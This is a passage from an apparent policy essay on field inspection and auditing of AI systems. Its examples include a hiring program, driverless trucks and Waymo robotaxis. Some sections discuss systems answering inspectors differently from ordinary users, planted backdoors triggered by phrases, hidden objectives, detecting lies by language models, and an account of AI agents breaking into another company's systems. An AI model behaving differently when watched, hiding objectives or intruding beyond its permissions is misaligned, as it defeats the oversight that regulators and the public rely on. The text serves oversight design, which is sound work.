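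| 100 | 3% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 1% | 26% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Almost 100% | 95% |

At the price TokenRhythm paid, 30,000 requests would cost about $24, so money is unlikely to stop an inspector. But someone has to prepare 30,000 CVs whose correct treatment is beyond dispute, and the provider has to let the inspector send them.

These limits hold only if the inspector draws the questions from the same mix of inputs that the system receives in real use. Suppose the inspectorate writes 300 tidy CVs in a standard layout, but 8 percent of real applicants upload a photograph of a printed CV, and the program wrongly rejects a fifth of those. Its true failure rate is at least 1.6 percent, yet the inspector sees no failures and reports a limit of 1 percent. The arithmetic is correct, but the limit would apply only if every applicant submitted a tidy CV in a standard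 layout.

The employer's log could help because it contains real applications. An officer could draw 300 at random from the past six months, remove the names and run them through the system again. But nobody has established the right answers for these applications, so a recruiter would have to assess them first. Handling real people's CVs would also raise privacy problems.

Choosing questions more cleverly doesn't reduce the number an inspector needs to ask, at least for the systems that matter most. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, consider a company that may change its model after an audit, as long as the model still gives the same answers to the auditor's questions. They prove that if the model is flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, no strategy for choosing questions does better than random sampling at estimating,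 for example, the gap in approval rates between men and women. This is because one answer from such a model doesn't constrain the rest. They conclude that regulators should get more than black-box access, an argument that advocates of specialist examination take much further.

The proof concerns estimates of an overall rate. An inspector who suspects a particular fault should still test for it directly. If three rejected applicants have complained and all three had uploaded photographs, testing 20 CVs with photographs will probably reveal more than testing 3,000 random ones. But the inspector can't use the result to say how often the program fails overall.

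### What an official query interface would need

The researchers who test models from outside mostly use the connections that providers sell to customers. This would be a nuisance for an officer who visits many employers, because products differ in how they take questions and how many they will answer. The car and casino checks suggest what an official interface might look like.

Such a test would need a fixed protocol so that one tool works on every hiring program. Ontario's gaming regulator, AGCO, advises that a standard method is the most efficient for the industry, and it requires slot machines to return their signatures whenever a central monitoring system requests them. The Washington State Gambling Commission's *EagleCheck and manufacturer signature list downloads* provides a list of approved signatures and a tool for checking files against it.

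The interface should also return a version identifier that covers the program, the underlying model and the settings in force. Lu and colleagues have proposed a list of authorised configurations, which is the most useful part of this, and they count regulators among the possible users of their method. The identifier alone would be weak evidence, but the officer could check it against the system's answers.

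A test account would let the officer submit invented CVs without putting imaginary people on the employer's shortlist. It has to use the employer's own instructions and cut-off, or the officer will be testing a different system from the one the employer uses. Rate limits need to be high enough for the sample. To get 300 answers within the 20 minutes that Missouri allows for checking a slot machine, the program would have to accept 15 applications a minute. Missouri also requires the machine to preserve the result of each check, so that there is a record if the operator disputes it.

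There should also be a rule for programs that don't respond. A hiring program that doesn't respond to the official interface should probably fail inspection, as a car with a missing or broken diagnostic port does. Otherwise, a provider with something to hide would do best not to answer.

Such an interface would take years to spread. Old slot machines stay in service for a long time, so Toms advises gaming regulators to set a date after which every new machine must support the standard, even if the regulators aren't ready to use it themselves. The wait would probably be shorter for AI, because providers can update their products much faster than casinos replace slot machines.

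The provider can tell when an inspector is using the test account, so the system could answer inspectors differently from everyone else. To check for this, the officer could send 150 applications through the official interface and a matching 150 through the employer's public application form, then compare the results. The officer would need the power to pose as an ordinary applicant, as Belgian inspectors may, or to buy access under a cover identity, as EU product authorities may.

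## Judging driverless vehicles by their conduct and by inspection before departure

An officer who watches a driverless car in traffic needs no test account or cover identity, because the car is already doing its ordinary work in public. On the third view, officials should therefore judge the car's visible behavior and have someone certify it before it sets out, and they need not examine the AI at the roadside. States already treat human drivers in roughly this way. A driver passes a test once, and after that the police watch how the person drives without trying to work out what they are thinking.

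Driverless vehicles are probably the only AI systems that field officers now meet routinely. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was making more than a million passenger trips a month in California by September 2025, according to the California State Assembly's background paper for legislators, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Driverless trucks are much rarer, but truck inspection bodies had to decide early what to do about them.

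### Inspecting a driverless truck at the depot

CVSA found its roadside procedures incompatible with driverless trucks. In a Level I inspection, the officer checks the driver's licence and driving hours, and also asks the driver to switch on the lights, release the parking brake and hold down the brake pedal while the officer measures the pushrods. Officers working under a truck also need to be sure that it won't move. A driver can also fix small problems on the spot. If an officer finds a loose strap on a driverless truck, the truck may have to wait hours for someone to come and tighten it.

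CVSA's answer is the enhanced inspection, done at the depot before the truck leaves. An inspector trained and certified by CVSA, normally an employee of the carrier, checks the mechanical parts and the sensors of the automated driving system (ADS). The truck must have no defects, whereas the roadside rule allows a truck with ten brakes to stay in service with one of them defective. A pass lasts 24 hours, so a truck on a longer trip needs another inspection on the way.

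Once the truck is moving, it sends officers an electronic message that it passed its pre-departure inspection and that its ADS is working. It may then bypass fixed inspection sites. Officers would still stop a truck that was plainly dangerous and examine one that had crashed.

In exchange for the bypass, the public gets far more frequent inspections. At current rates, the average large truck or bus in the United States goes nearly five years between roadside inspections, while a driverless truck in the CVSA scheme could be inspected every working day. But the inspector works for a company that loses money whenever the truck stands idle, and American logging devices have shown how badly self-certification can go. European tachograph workshops have a similar conflict of interest, which authorities try to control with unannounced audits. Officers could similarly stop a few driverless trucks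 at random and repeat the inspection, although a general right to bypass inspection sites makes this harder.

California has been more cautious. It began allowing heavy driverless vehicles on its roads in April 2026, but they must still stop at California Highway Patrol (CHP) weigh stations, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A truck that had passed a CVSA inspection would still have to stop.

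The enhanced inspection and Level VIII, CVSA's electronic inspection, both involve a wireless message from a moving truck, but the enhanced inspection is physical and its message only reports the result. A Level VIII inspection consists entirely of the message, so officers still have to check the brakes in ordinary roadside inspections. Much of the Level VIII message concerns the driver, and a driverless truck would leave those fields blank unless a remote driver were involved. (California holds remote drivers of heavy vehicles to the usual limit of 11 hours' driving in a 14-hour shift.) Level VIII is still on trial, so officers can't yet rely on it for any kind of truck.

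### California's notice of noncompliance

For years, a California police officer who saw a driverless car make an illegal turn had no driver to ticket. A 2024 state law created a substitute, the "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", addressed to the manufacturer. Police have been able to issue it since 1 July 2026, according to the law firm Covington.

The officer writes down the alleged violation, licence plate, date, time and place, and confirms that the autonomous technology was engaged. The notice goes wherever the car's registration and insurance papers are kept. The manufacturer then has 72 hours from receipt to pass it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). If the officer reasonably believes the driving posed a clear danger of injury to others, the officer can ask for a priority review, which cuts the deadline to 24 hours.

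The DMV may then request data that an officer at the roadside cannot see. According to the California State Assembly paper, these data include the vehicle's speed and acceleration, its distance from relevant objects in its path and their relative speed, and the software's commands to accelerate, brake and steer.

Suppose an officer sees a driverless car fail to stop for a woman on a crossing. If the brake command came when she was 8 metres away, the software reacted late. If it came at 30 metres and the car hardly slowed, the brakes are the more likely cause. If she doesn't appear in the plots at all, the system probably never detected her. An ordinary event data recorder can't distinguish a late reaction from a failure to detect her. The DMV may also request video, but only from the start of the police stop, which could be after she had crossed.

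The weak point is that the DMV relies on the manufacturer to submit evidence against itself. Police need not send the department a copy of the notice, and the Assembly paper finds it unclear how they could check that the manufacturer had submitted the original. If the company lost the notice, the DMV might never know it existed. Requiring the officer to email the DMV a copy would solve most of this.

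| | Human driver | Driverless vehicle in California |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to drive | Licence, after a driving test | Permit, after test miles and a written safety case |
| Who answers for a moving violation | The driver | The manufacturer |
| Who informs the DMV | The court, after a conviction | The manufacturer |
| Penalty for one violation | A fine | None specified |
| Repeated violations | Suspension after a certain number | Restrictions, if the DMV decides on them |

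The most obvious objection to the notice is that it carries no set penalty. A human driver pays a fine for a traffic ticket and loses the licence after enough of them, but the regulations do not specify what happens after one notice or many.

Fines might not achieve much here, though. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) reports that San Francisco gave Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and 17 July 2026, and that the company paid $957,008, or about $115 a ticket. The rate rose from 11 tickets a day in 2025 to 21 a day in 2026, which may only reflect more cars making more trips, but the fines did not end the illegal parking. A company of that size can treat a $115 ticket as a cost of doing business, but not the loss of its permit, so a notice could matter more than a fine if the DMV acted on it.

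People outside the DMV cannot easily tell whether it acts on the notices police issue. There appears to be no public count of notices issued since July, or any public list of the DMV's responses. The parking figures are available because the city keeps them. Publishing a monthly table of notices by company, violation and outcome would cost the DMV very little. Without one, it is impossible to tell whether police are using their new power.

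### Was the software driving?

Before issuing a notice, the officer has to confirm that the ADS was engaged, and checking whether anyone is in the driver's seat isn't enough. California allows remote drivers, who control a vehicle in real time from elsewhere, and its autonomous vehicle rules also cover cars in which a person sits behind the wheel and the software drives only part of the time.

An officer can tell whether the ADS is engaged from a visual indicator that the regulations require on the vehicle. Covington warns that this requirement may encroach on federal authority over vehicle design, so a manufacturer could challenge it. Each manufacturer must also give emergency services a plan that explains how to tell whether the vehicle is in autonomous mode. The vehicle must have a voice link on which the company's remote staff answer within 30 seconds, so the officer can also ask them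 whether the ADS is engaged.

However, the manufacturer builds the indicator, writes the plan and employs the person on the voice link, so none of them is independent evidence, though all may be reliable. The recorder that California requires in these vehicles wouldn't help much either. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, it covers the 30 seconds before a collision, and most traffic violations don't end in one. The handover log that the UN rules and China require for automated cars would be better suited to checking violations, since it doesn't depend on a crash.

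Whether a person or the software was driving will rarely be disputed for a robotaxi, because its operator has no reason to pretend that a person was. The question is much more likely to matter for privately owned cars with part-time automation, where the driver may blame the software and the manufacturer may blame the driver.

### Restrictions short of a ban

Until April 2026, the DMV could formally sanction a company that broke its rules only by suspending or revoking its permit, and it did so sparingly. In August 2023, robotaxis from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, blocked emergency responders, froze at intersections and collided with a fire engine. The DMV did not want to shut the service down, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. It took away Cruise's permit only after a serious crash that October, amid claims that the company had misrepresented what happened.

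The new regulations give the department intermediate options. It can reduce the number of vehicles, limit where and when they operate, restrict their speed, keep them off the road in certain weather, or require a person on board. To have a restriction lifted, the manufacturer submits data showing how it has dealt with the problem.

The DMV can order a provider to keep its whole fleet off one type of road without stopping the rest of its service. It issued such an order in November 2026.

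### Waymo and the freeways

In the spring, a passenger posted a video of a Waymo speeding through construction cones and past police, according to Barmann (2026) in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*. The DMV dates a group of similar incidents to 18 May. Waymo stopped using freeways that month, and in June it recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis, according to Miller (2026) in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. Waymo reported to the federal government more than a dozen cases of its vehicles entering closed freeway work zones.

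Waymo updated its software and began returning to freeways in late July. On 5 November, three of its vehicles entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, CHP officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco so that debris could be cleared. A Waymo reached the front of the queue and tried to get past. The officers moved their patrol cars to block it, and one swerved into the gap it was heading for. The Waymo eventually rejoined the stopped traffic. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that video of the incident drew more than 3.3 million views.

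The DMV restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November, barring its driverless vehicles from every freeway in the state. The department found that the vehicles' repeated incursions into work zones where people and equipment were present were an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo replied that the encounters in the Route 101 work zones had caused no injuries or collisions.

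Press accounts of the order do not explain how the DMV learned of the two incidents. A notice of noncompliance seems unlikely for the Interstate 280 incident, since Potter found no report of a citation and the CHP said it had not been in contact with Waymo before or afterwards. The video was circulating widely in the days before the order, so the department may have seen it. The Assembly paper acknowledges that the DMV had previously known of robotaxis stuck in traffic only through social media and news reports. The department could have heard about the Burlingame vehicles from the highway workers, the police or Waymo.

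The order also led Waymo to suspend freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California DMV has no authority. Waymo kept its service on ordinary streets and continued testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. As of 18 November, the DMV had given no date for lifting the restriction.

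This is the best evidence so far for judging AI by its conduct. The DMV acted within a week of the incidents, before anyone was hurt. It had dates, places and a pattern, and did not have to find out why the cars misread the cones. The officers on Interstate 280 dealt with the immediate danger using only their cars.

The episode is weaker evidence for field inspection, because nothing suggests that a routine check or a police notice started the process. It also took six months. Waymo had withdrawn its cars, changed the software and returned to the freeways in the summer, and only new incursions showed that the repair was inadequate. Judging vehicles by their conduct means waiting for failures in public, and construction workers were the people nearest to these failures.

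Conduct is even less useful for deciding when the cars may return. Waymo must provide sufficient evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). A car barred from the freeway can't demonstrate this in ordinary service, so the evidence has to come from simulation or test drives with a specialist on board, and the company will collect most of it.

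If the cars correctly handled every work zone in a random sample of 3,000, the DMV could be 95 percent confident that they fail at no more than about one in 1,000. The published conditions don't include a number like this. A small set of staged closures with tidy rows of cones would establish far less, because real closures are often untidy.

### Driving judgement and the depot pass

An enhanced inspection would probably not have kept those Waymos off the freeway. Waymo's summer repair was a software update that included "advanced scene recognition", which suggests that the cars' hardware was sound and the software misinterpreted the scene. A depot inspector who found clean sensors and good brakes would have passed the cars. A certificate that a truck is fit to leave is therefore strong evidence that it can stop, but much weaker evidence that it will stop when it should.

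Supporters of the view can reply that California tests a vehicle's judgement through the permit process, not the depot inspection. A manufacturer of ordinary cars must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can offer a commercial service. For heavy trucks, each figure is 500,000. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, which is a written, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough. It has to address at least 14 areas that the DMV has identified, and the department may bring in outside experts to review it.

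Test miles are good at exposing common faults. By the same arithmetic as before, 500,000 miles without a particular kind of failure imply, with 95 percent confidence, that it happens no more than about once in 170,000 miles. That limit would be reassuring for missed turns, but it provides almost no evidence about deaths, since Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each person killed on the road. The safety case has to supply the rest of the evidence, and a police officer can't evaluate it, so the third view still needs specialists in the permit office even if it can do without them at the roadside.

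A fault can also stay hidden until it causes a crash. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test vehicle hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. Federal investigators found that tiny rounding errors in the software's calculations had combined in a rare way, so that a diagnostic check could mistake them for an error in the vehicle's location. The ADS shut itself down, and the vehicle crashed within 2.5 seconds. No inspector at a depot or a roadside would have found this fault. But the DMV didn't need the explanation to withdraw the permit, and the investigators had the time and access to find it afterwards.

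### Conduct that nobody sees

Police see only a tiny part of what a large fleet does. San Francisco's transport officials argued in 2023 that the robotaxi failures reported to the city were probably a fraction of the total, because most reports concerned late-night hours, when few people are around to notice, and many witnesses wouldn't think to call the emergency number. During a power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. The city's dispatchers called the company 31 times to have vehicles moved, about one call for every 50 stops, and were on hold for 53 minutes during one of those calls.

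California now tries to fill the gap by requiring manufacturers to report every time a driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane and needs a person to drive it away or retrieve it. They must state how long the vehicle was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether it was on rail tracks. For vehicles in testing, they must also report hard braking, which the regulations define as losing at least 3 metres per second of speed, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more.

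The definition of hard braking is one of the few rules for AI conduct as precise as the 20 percent brake rule. Hard braking also has a plausible link to harm, because rear-end collisions made up 58 percent of the autonomous vehicle crashes reported to the DMV between 2018 and 2022. But a roadside officer can't measure deceleration by eye, so the DMV depends on the manufacturer to count hard-braking events. An officer who noted the time and place of a few sudden stops could at least check later whether they appeared in the company's report.

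### A hiring program has no street

The program that ranks job applicants works out of public view. Each applicant sees one email, and a labour inspector in the employer's lobby would not see the program rank anyone. Nobody is in a position to film its mistakes, as passengers and other drivers filmed Waymo's. Most AI systems in offices are similarly hidden. A public chatbot is closer to a driverless car, because officials can at least observe how it responds to anyone who writes to it.

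One reply is that inspectors can send invented applications and observe how the program handles them, but this is a form of outside testing and has the same limits. Another is that a law could require employers to publish results, such as the shares of men and women that the program shortlists. Officials could then monitor those results, although a difference between the shares can have several causes, and at a small employer it may be due to chance.

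California's procedure may be more useful to a labour inspectorate than the idea behind it of judging a system by its visible conduct. An inspector who found a plainly qualified applicant among the rejections could issue a notice to the provider, which would have 72 hours to hand over that applicant's score, the program version used and the program's reading of the CV. The inspector would also send a copy of the notice directly to the regulator, which would then not have to rely on the provider to forward it. If notices from inspections of several employers pointed to the same fault, for example in reading photographed CVs, the regulator could bar the program from rejecting applicants based on photographed CVs until the provider corrected the fault. Employers could keep using the rest of the program in the meantime.

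## The case for specialist examination with deeper access

Supporters of the fourth view would leave inspection to specialists who can examine the system's internals and the company's records. They argue that short outside checks reveal too little to help correct most serious faults in AI systems. For example, a provider whose program misreads photographed CVs must find out why before it can fix the problem, and an inspector who sees only the scores can't help with that. Supporters also argue that these checks may do harm, because an employer whose program has passed one will overstate the result to applicants and courts.

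The technical argument comes mainly from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). The paper covers structured evaluations by experts, not visits by field officials. But if black-box access is too little for an expert's audit, it seems unlikely to be enough for an officer with 20 minutes.

### What outputs leave out

An AI system accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so testing will usually miss a fault with an unlikely trigger. Suppose someone has planted a backdoor that makes the hiring program give full marks to any CV containing a certain three-word phrase. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion such phrases, so even 30,000 test CVs will almost certainly not include the right one. An auditor with the training data could look for phrases that appear suspiciously often in CVs with high scores.

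Outputs can also mislead. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased, and a provider that knows the test can adjust the system's answers without correcting the underlying bias. The system's explanations don't solve this, because they are outputs too.

With the weights, an auditor can calculate gradients, which show how much the output would change with a small change to each part of the input, and use them to guide the search for failures. Researchers used the weights of open models to develop some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose own weights are private. Auditors can also fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo nearly all of a language model's safety training, so it may expose abilities that ordinary questions don't.

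Internal activity can sometimes provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its user's politics. An auditor who only reads conversations can do no more than collect cases in which it didn't pander. An auditor with access to the internal activity can train a classifier to predict from it whether the user is liberal or conservative. If the classifier does no better than chance, the chatbot probably lacks the information it would need to pander. The same method could test whether the hiring program infers an applicant's sex from a CV with the name removed. Finding that it does would be weaker evidence of a fault, because the program might infer a trait and never use it.

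For a hiring program, the provider's files may be more useful to an auditor than the weights. Casper and colleagues call access to these files "outside-the-box" access. The files include the training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results. Matched applications, for example, can't reveal that a program marks down career gaps unless the applications differ in those gaps. An auditor who learned that the provider had trained the program on decisions by employers who rejected people with gaps would know to test for this.

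Companies object that deep access could leak their trade secrets or the model itself. To reduce that risk, auditors could sign confidentiality agreements and work either in a secure room at the company or through an interface that runs their analysis without releasing the weights. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors into nuclear facilities on comparable terms. But these arrangements take preparation, so they don't suit a surprise visit by an officer who isn't a specialist.

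### What later experiments found

Practice has changed little since 2024. Most outside evaluations still relied on black-box access when Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) published *Frontier AI Auditing*. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add that the results of such evaluations depend heavily on the evaluator's skill in drawing out what a model can do.

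Later research suggests that the value of deeper access depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied what each could see. In the first task, the auditor estimated the gap between two groups' average results in 1,650 simple classifiers. Asking a classifier more questions reduced the typical error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the auditing network was reasonably large. Seeing the classifier's internals reduced it by only 1 to 3 points, which makes sense because a gap between averages is a fact about outputs. The result is encouraging for labour inspectors, whose main question about a hiring program also concerns a gap between groups.

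In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a question with the model's response to a different one. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditor by how often it rated a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.5, however many questions it asked. Access to the classifier's raw score and internal layers raised the average to roughly 0.7, which is a large improvement but not enough to make the auditor reliable.

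The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. The auditor scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, it scored 0.98, and further layers added almost nothing on average. A provider might therefore satisfy such an auditor without handing over the whole model. However, when the lies differed from those the auditor had trained on, its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access, and it was near chance for one kind of lie. A specialist who relied on the 0.99 would give the same false reassurance that critics expect from field checks.

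Goyal and colleagues also cite a 2025 exercise in which a team with access to a model's weights and training data found an objective its trainers had hidden in it, while a team limited to ordinary queries did not. This result supports the 2024 argument, at least for hidden objectives.

The case for deeper access may be even stronger for the newest models. Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic on interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey expects that reading outputs and written reasoning may become a less dependable way to catch problems. An agent's log of its own reasoning would become less useful for the same reason.

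### Does a safety test need a causal theory?

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) make the more radical objection that nobody can establish in advance that a deep learning system is safe, however good the tests. A safety test is useful only if its result carries over to untested cases. They argue that this requires a causal theory connecting the tested cases to the untested ones, and that deep learning has no such theory.

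Because force equals mass times acceleration, a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds, where the force is smaller. Drug trials similarly rely on the theory that the right dose depends partly on body weight. A deep learning system, by contrast, sets billions of weights to exploit any correlation that helps in training. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator testing a talking toy with requests where, by chance, all the dangerous ones contain the word "help" and none of the safe ones do. The toy could pass by refusing any request with that word, then comply when a child asks for "instructions for building a bomb".

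The premise that carry-over requires a causal theory is the weakest part of the argument. An inspector can test 300 random CVs and put a limit on the failure rate without any theory of how the program works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieved pain. Stanovsky and colleagues reply to a version of this objection that developers who adjust a model until it passes end up fitting it to the test. That is a good reason to distrust a fixed set of questions, but a new random sample drawn after the provider has finished the version avoids the problem.

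Sampling does fail when the inputs change, for example when applicants start writing their CVs with a new tool. A causal theory might predict how the program would handle those CVs, but last year's sample can't. The argument therefore succeeds against guarantees of safety but is much weaker against estimates of how often a system fails under present conditions.

Specialists also face the problem of not knowing which features a model relies on. Stanovsky and colleagues argue that full disclosure of the model's training data and design would not solve it, because neither reveals those features. Mathematical proof is difficult too. Even checking that a large language model always starts a sentence with a capital letter is NP-complete, so the computing required appears to become impractical as models grow. Specialists could solve the problem only by extracting a causal theory from the model itself.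 Without one, they can still find particular faults, as the investigators of the Pony.ai crash did, but they can't certify that there are no others.

Stanovsky and colleagues propose a remedy that would give field officials more to do. In high-risk uses, a person would have to oversee the AI and answer for the decision, regardless of the system's test results, while low-risk products would carry warning labels. They worry that this person may approve the AI's decisions without properly reviewing them. An officer can check for this in the hiring program's log, where HR-2's nine-second review would stand out, whereas an expert examining the model's weights would learn nothing about HR-2.

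### One incident, three investigators

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses an invented incident to show what difference access makes after something has gone wrong. A financial advice firm uses another company's AI agent, which can look up stored documents and carry out transactions. Over several weeks the agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be false examples in the fine-tuning data, a corrupted document, instructions hidden in something the agent read, a model update, or weak controls on transactions.

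| | Provider (white-box) | Advice firm (partial access) | Regulator (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence it can collect | Weights, fine-tuning data and training settings, as well as records of use | Logs, prompts, client history, stored documents, transactions and control checks | Reported outputs and whatever the firm supplies |
| What it can preserve | Signed copies of the weights and data | Dated copies of the logs and documents | Transcripts and reported version numbers |
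| What it can establish | False fine-tuning examples are linked to the steering | The suspect document alone doesn't reproduce the behaviour, and the control checks ran as configured | The agent behaves harmfully in a systematic way, for unknown reasons |
| Confidence | High | Medium | Low |

By the time the regulator investigates, the provider has updated the model, so the regulator can't be sure of testing the version that caused the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want providers to issue verifiable, time-stamped statements linking each observed behaviour to the exact model and settings that produced it.

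The table supports deeper access, but only the provider whose training data contained the false examples can identify the cause. That provider has a strong incentive to blame the firm's documents, and an outside specialist would need the same access to check its account. Even then, "high" confidence is relative, because Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat methods for tracing a behaviour to training data as giving indications, not proof. They have not yet tested their framework on a set of real investigations.

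Some evidence also disappears quickly. The text in the agent's context when it acted may be lost when the request ends unless someone logged it, and the firm's stored documents change as staff edit them. Weights and training data last much longer. A field official with roughly the firm's level of access who copied its records on the first day might save evidence that an expert arriving a month later could not recover.

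### What field checks can add

A field check may only need to pick out cases for specialists, who can't examine everything, as a radio reading picks out trucks for inspection. In August 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported on how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days on the investigation, or 18 working days in all. At that rate, 30 specialists each working 220 days a year could complete about 370 examinations a year, which might cover the main providers but not the employers who use their products.

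A backdoor or a hidden objective may never produce an output that makes an officer suspicious, so specialists who examined only what officers referred to them would miss the faults that most need their skills. They would have to choose some systems themselves, preferably at the provider, where one examination can cover a model that thousands of employers use. Officers could then check that each employer was using the version the specialists had examined, much as casino inspectors match a slot machine to the laboratory's copy.

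Officers would also see things that specialists might not. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outside researchers and users often observe behaviour that may not appear in controlled tests, and that nobody sees everything. An expert at the provider's office could study the hiring program for a month without learning that one employer had raised its cut-off from 40 to 50.

### How much can specialists see inside a model?

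Access to a model's weights does not by itself let an examiner understand how the model works. Anthropic's interpretability team long sought a full account of how its models work, but Lindsey reports that this has proven difficult and that the team now focuses on work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. It has had more success with tools that translate internal activity into text. Anthropic uses such tools in monitoring, although they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

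Cammarata is less cautious. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers can now understand most neurons, the small units that make up a network, even in models with trillions of parameters. His best-known example is a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cats and cars. He found that it was detecting a V shape common to both, although researchers had taken it as a sign that networks pack unrelated ideas together.

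Cammarata, who works at the AI startup Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, quotes two sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work. If Cammarata is right, specialists may eventually be able to supply some of the causal theory that Stanovsky and colleagues say is missing. For now, an auditor with full access can investigate a suspicion far better than an officer can, but neither can explain everything a large model does.

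### Auditors hired by the companies

The United States is relying on specialists hired by the AI companies themselves. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety. The companies are also to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The commitments are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

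Speed is the main argument for this arrangement. A company can sign a contract with an auditor in weeks, while a law granting officials access to model weights could take years. Companies may also show more to an auditor who owes them confidentiality than to a government office. Listed companies similarly pay the firms that audit their accounts.

Financial auditors in the United States must register with a public oversight board and follow its standards, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act limits their conflicts of interest. The published milestones for the AI companies include no comparable rules and do not specify how much access an auditor must get. An auditor who depends on a company for the next contract has a reason not to press for more access.

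METR's investigation at OpenAI shows how much a company can control even when it lets outsiders in. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove any non-public information from their report. Goyal and colleagues also describe a broader trade-off between having a few evaluators who work inside companies and get a lot of access, and having many independent evaluators who get little. A regulator could avoid some of that trade-off by choosing the auditor and setting the minimum access, while the company pays.

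Even a thorough audit under the current commitments might not help a labour inspector. The White House says the planned controls are meant to keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. An auditor could verify those controls without looking at how a program built on a model ranks job applicants.

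## Whether an inspector can be shown a false picture

A company can mislead an inspector by altering a log, leaving events out of it or handing over only part of it, or by having its system answer officials differently from everyone else. Specialists face this risk too, because much of what they examine comes from the company, but it is greatest for an officer who has 20 minutes and reads only what a recorder or an official interface supplies. Conduct in public is the hardest thing to fake. If a driverless car enters a closed work zone, witnesses can see it, although California still depends on the manufacturer for data on why it did so.

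### A chain of fingerprints

The usual defence against altered records is a hash chain. A hash function turns each log entry into a short fingerprint. Each fingerprint covers both the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint, so it depends on everything earlier in the log.

Suppose the hiring program's log records that a manager spent 12, 9 and 5 seconds reviewing three rejections. A very simple rule, used here for illustration, computes each entry's fingerprint by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 3, adding 7 times the number of seconds, and keeping the last three digits. The first entry has no previous fingerprint, so its own is 7 × 12 = 84, written 084. The second is 3 × 84 + 7 × 9 = 315, and the third is 3 × 315 + 7 × 5 = 980.

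Somebody later changes the nine-second review to 90 seconds because nine looks bad.

| Entry | Review time | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change to entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 seconds | 084 | 084 |
| 2 | 9 seconds, changed to 90 | 315 | 882 |
| 3 | 5 seconds | 980 | 681 |

An inspector who recalculates the chain gets 882 for entry two, where the log still has 315. Replacing 315 with 882 doesn't hide the change, because entry three, which nobody touched, then comes out as 681 while the log has 980. It would be easy to find another review time that gives the same fingerprint under this toy rule, but it is practically impossible with a real hash function.

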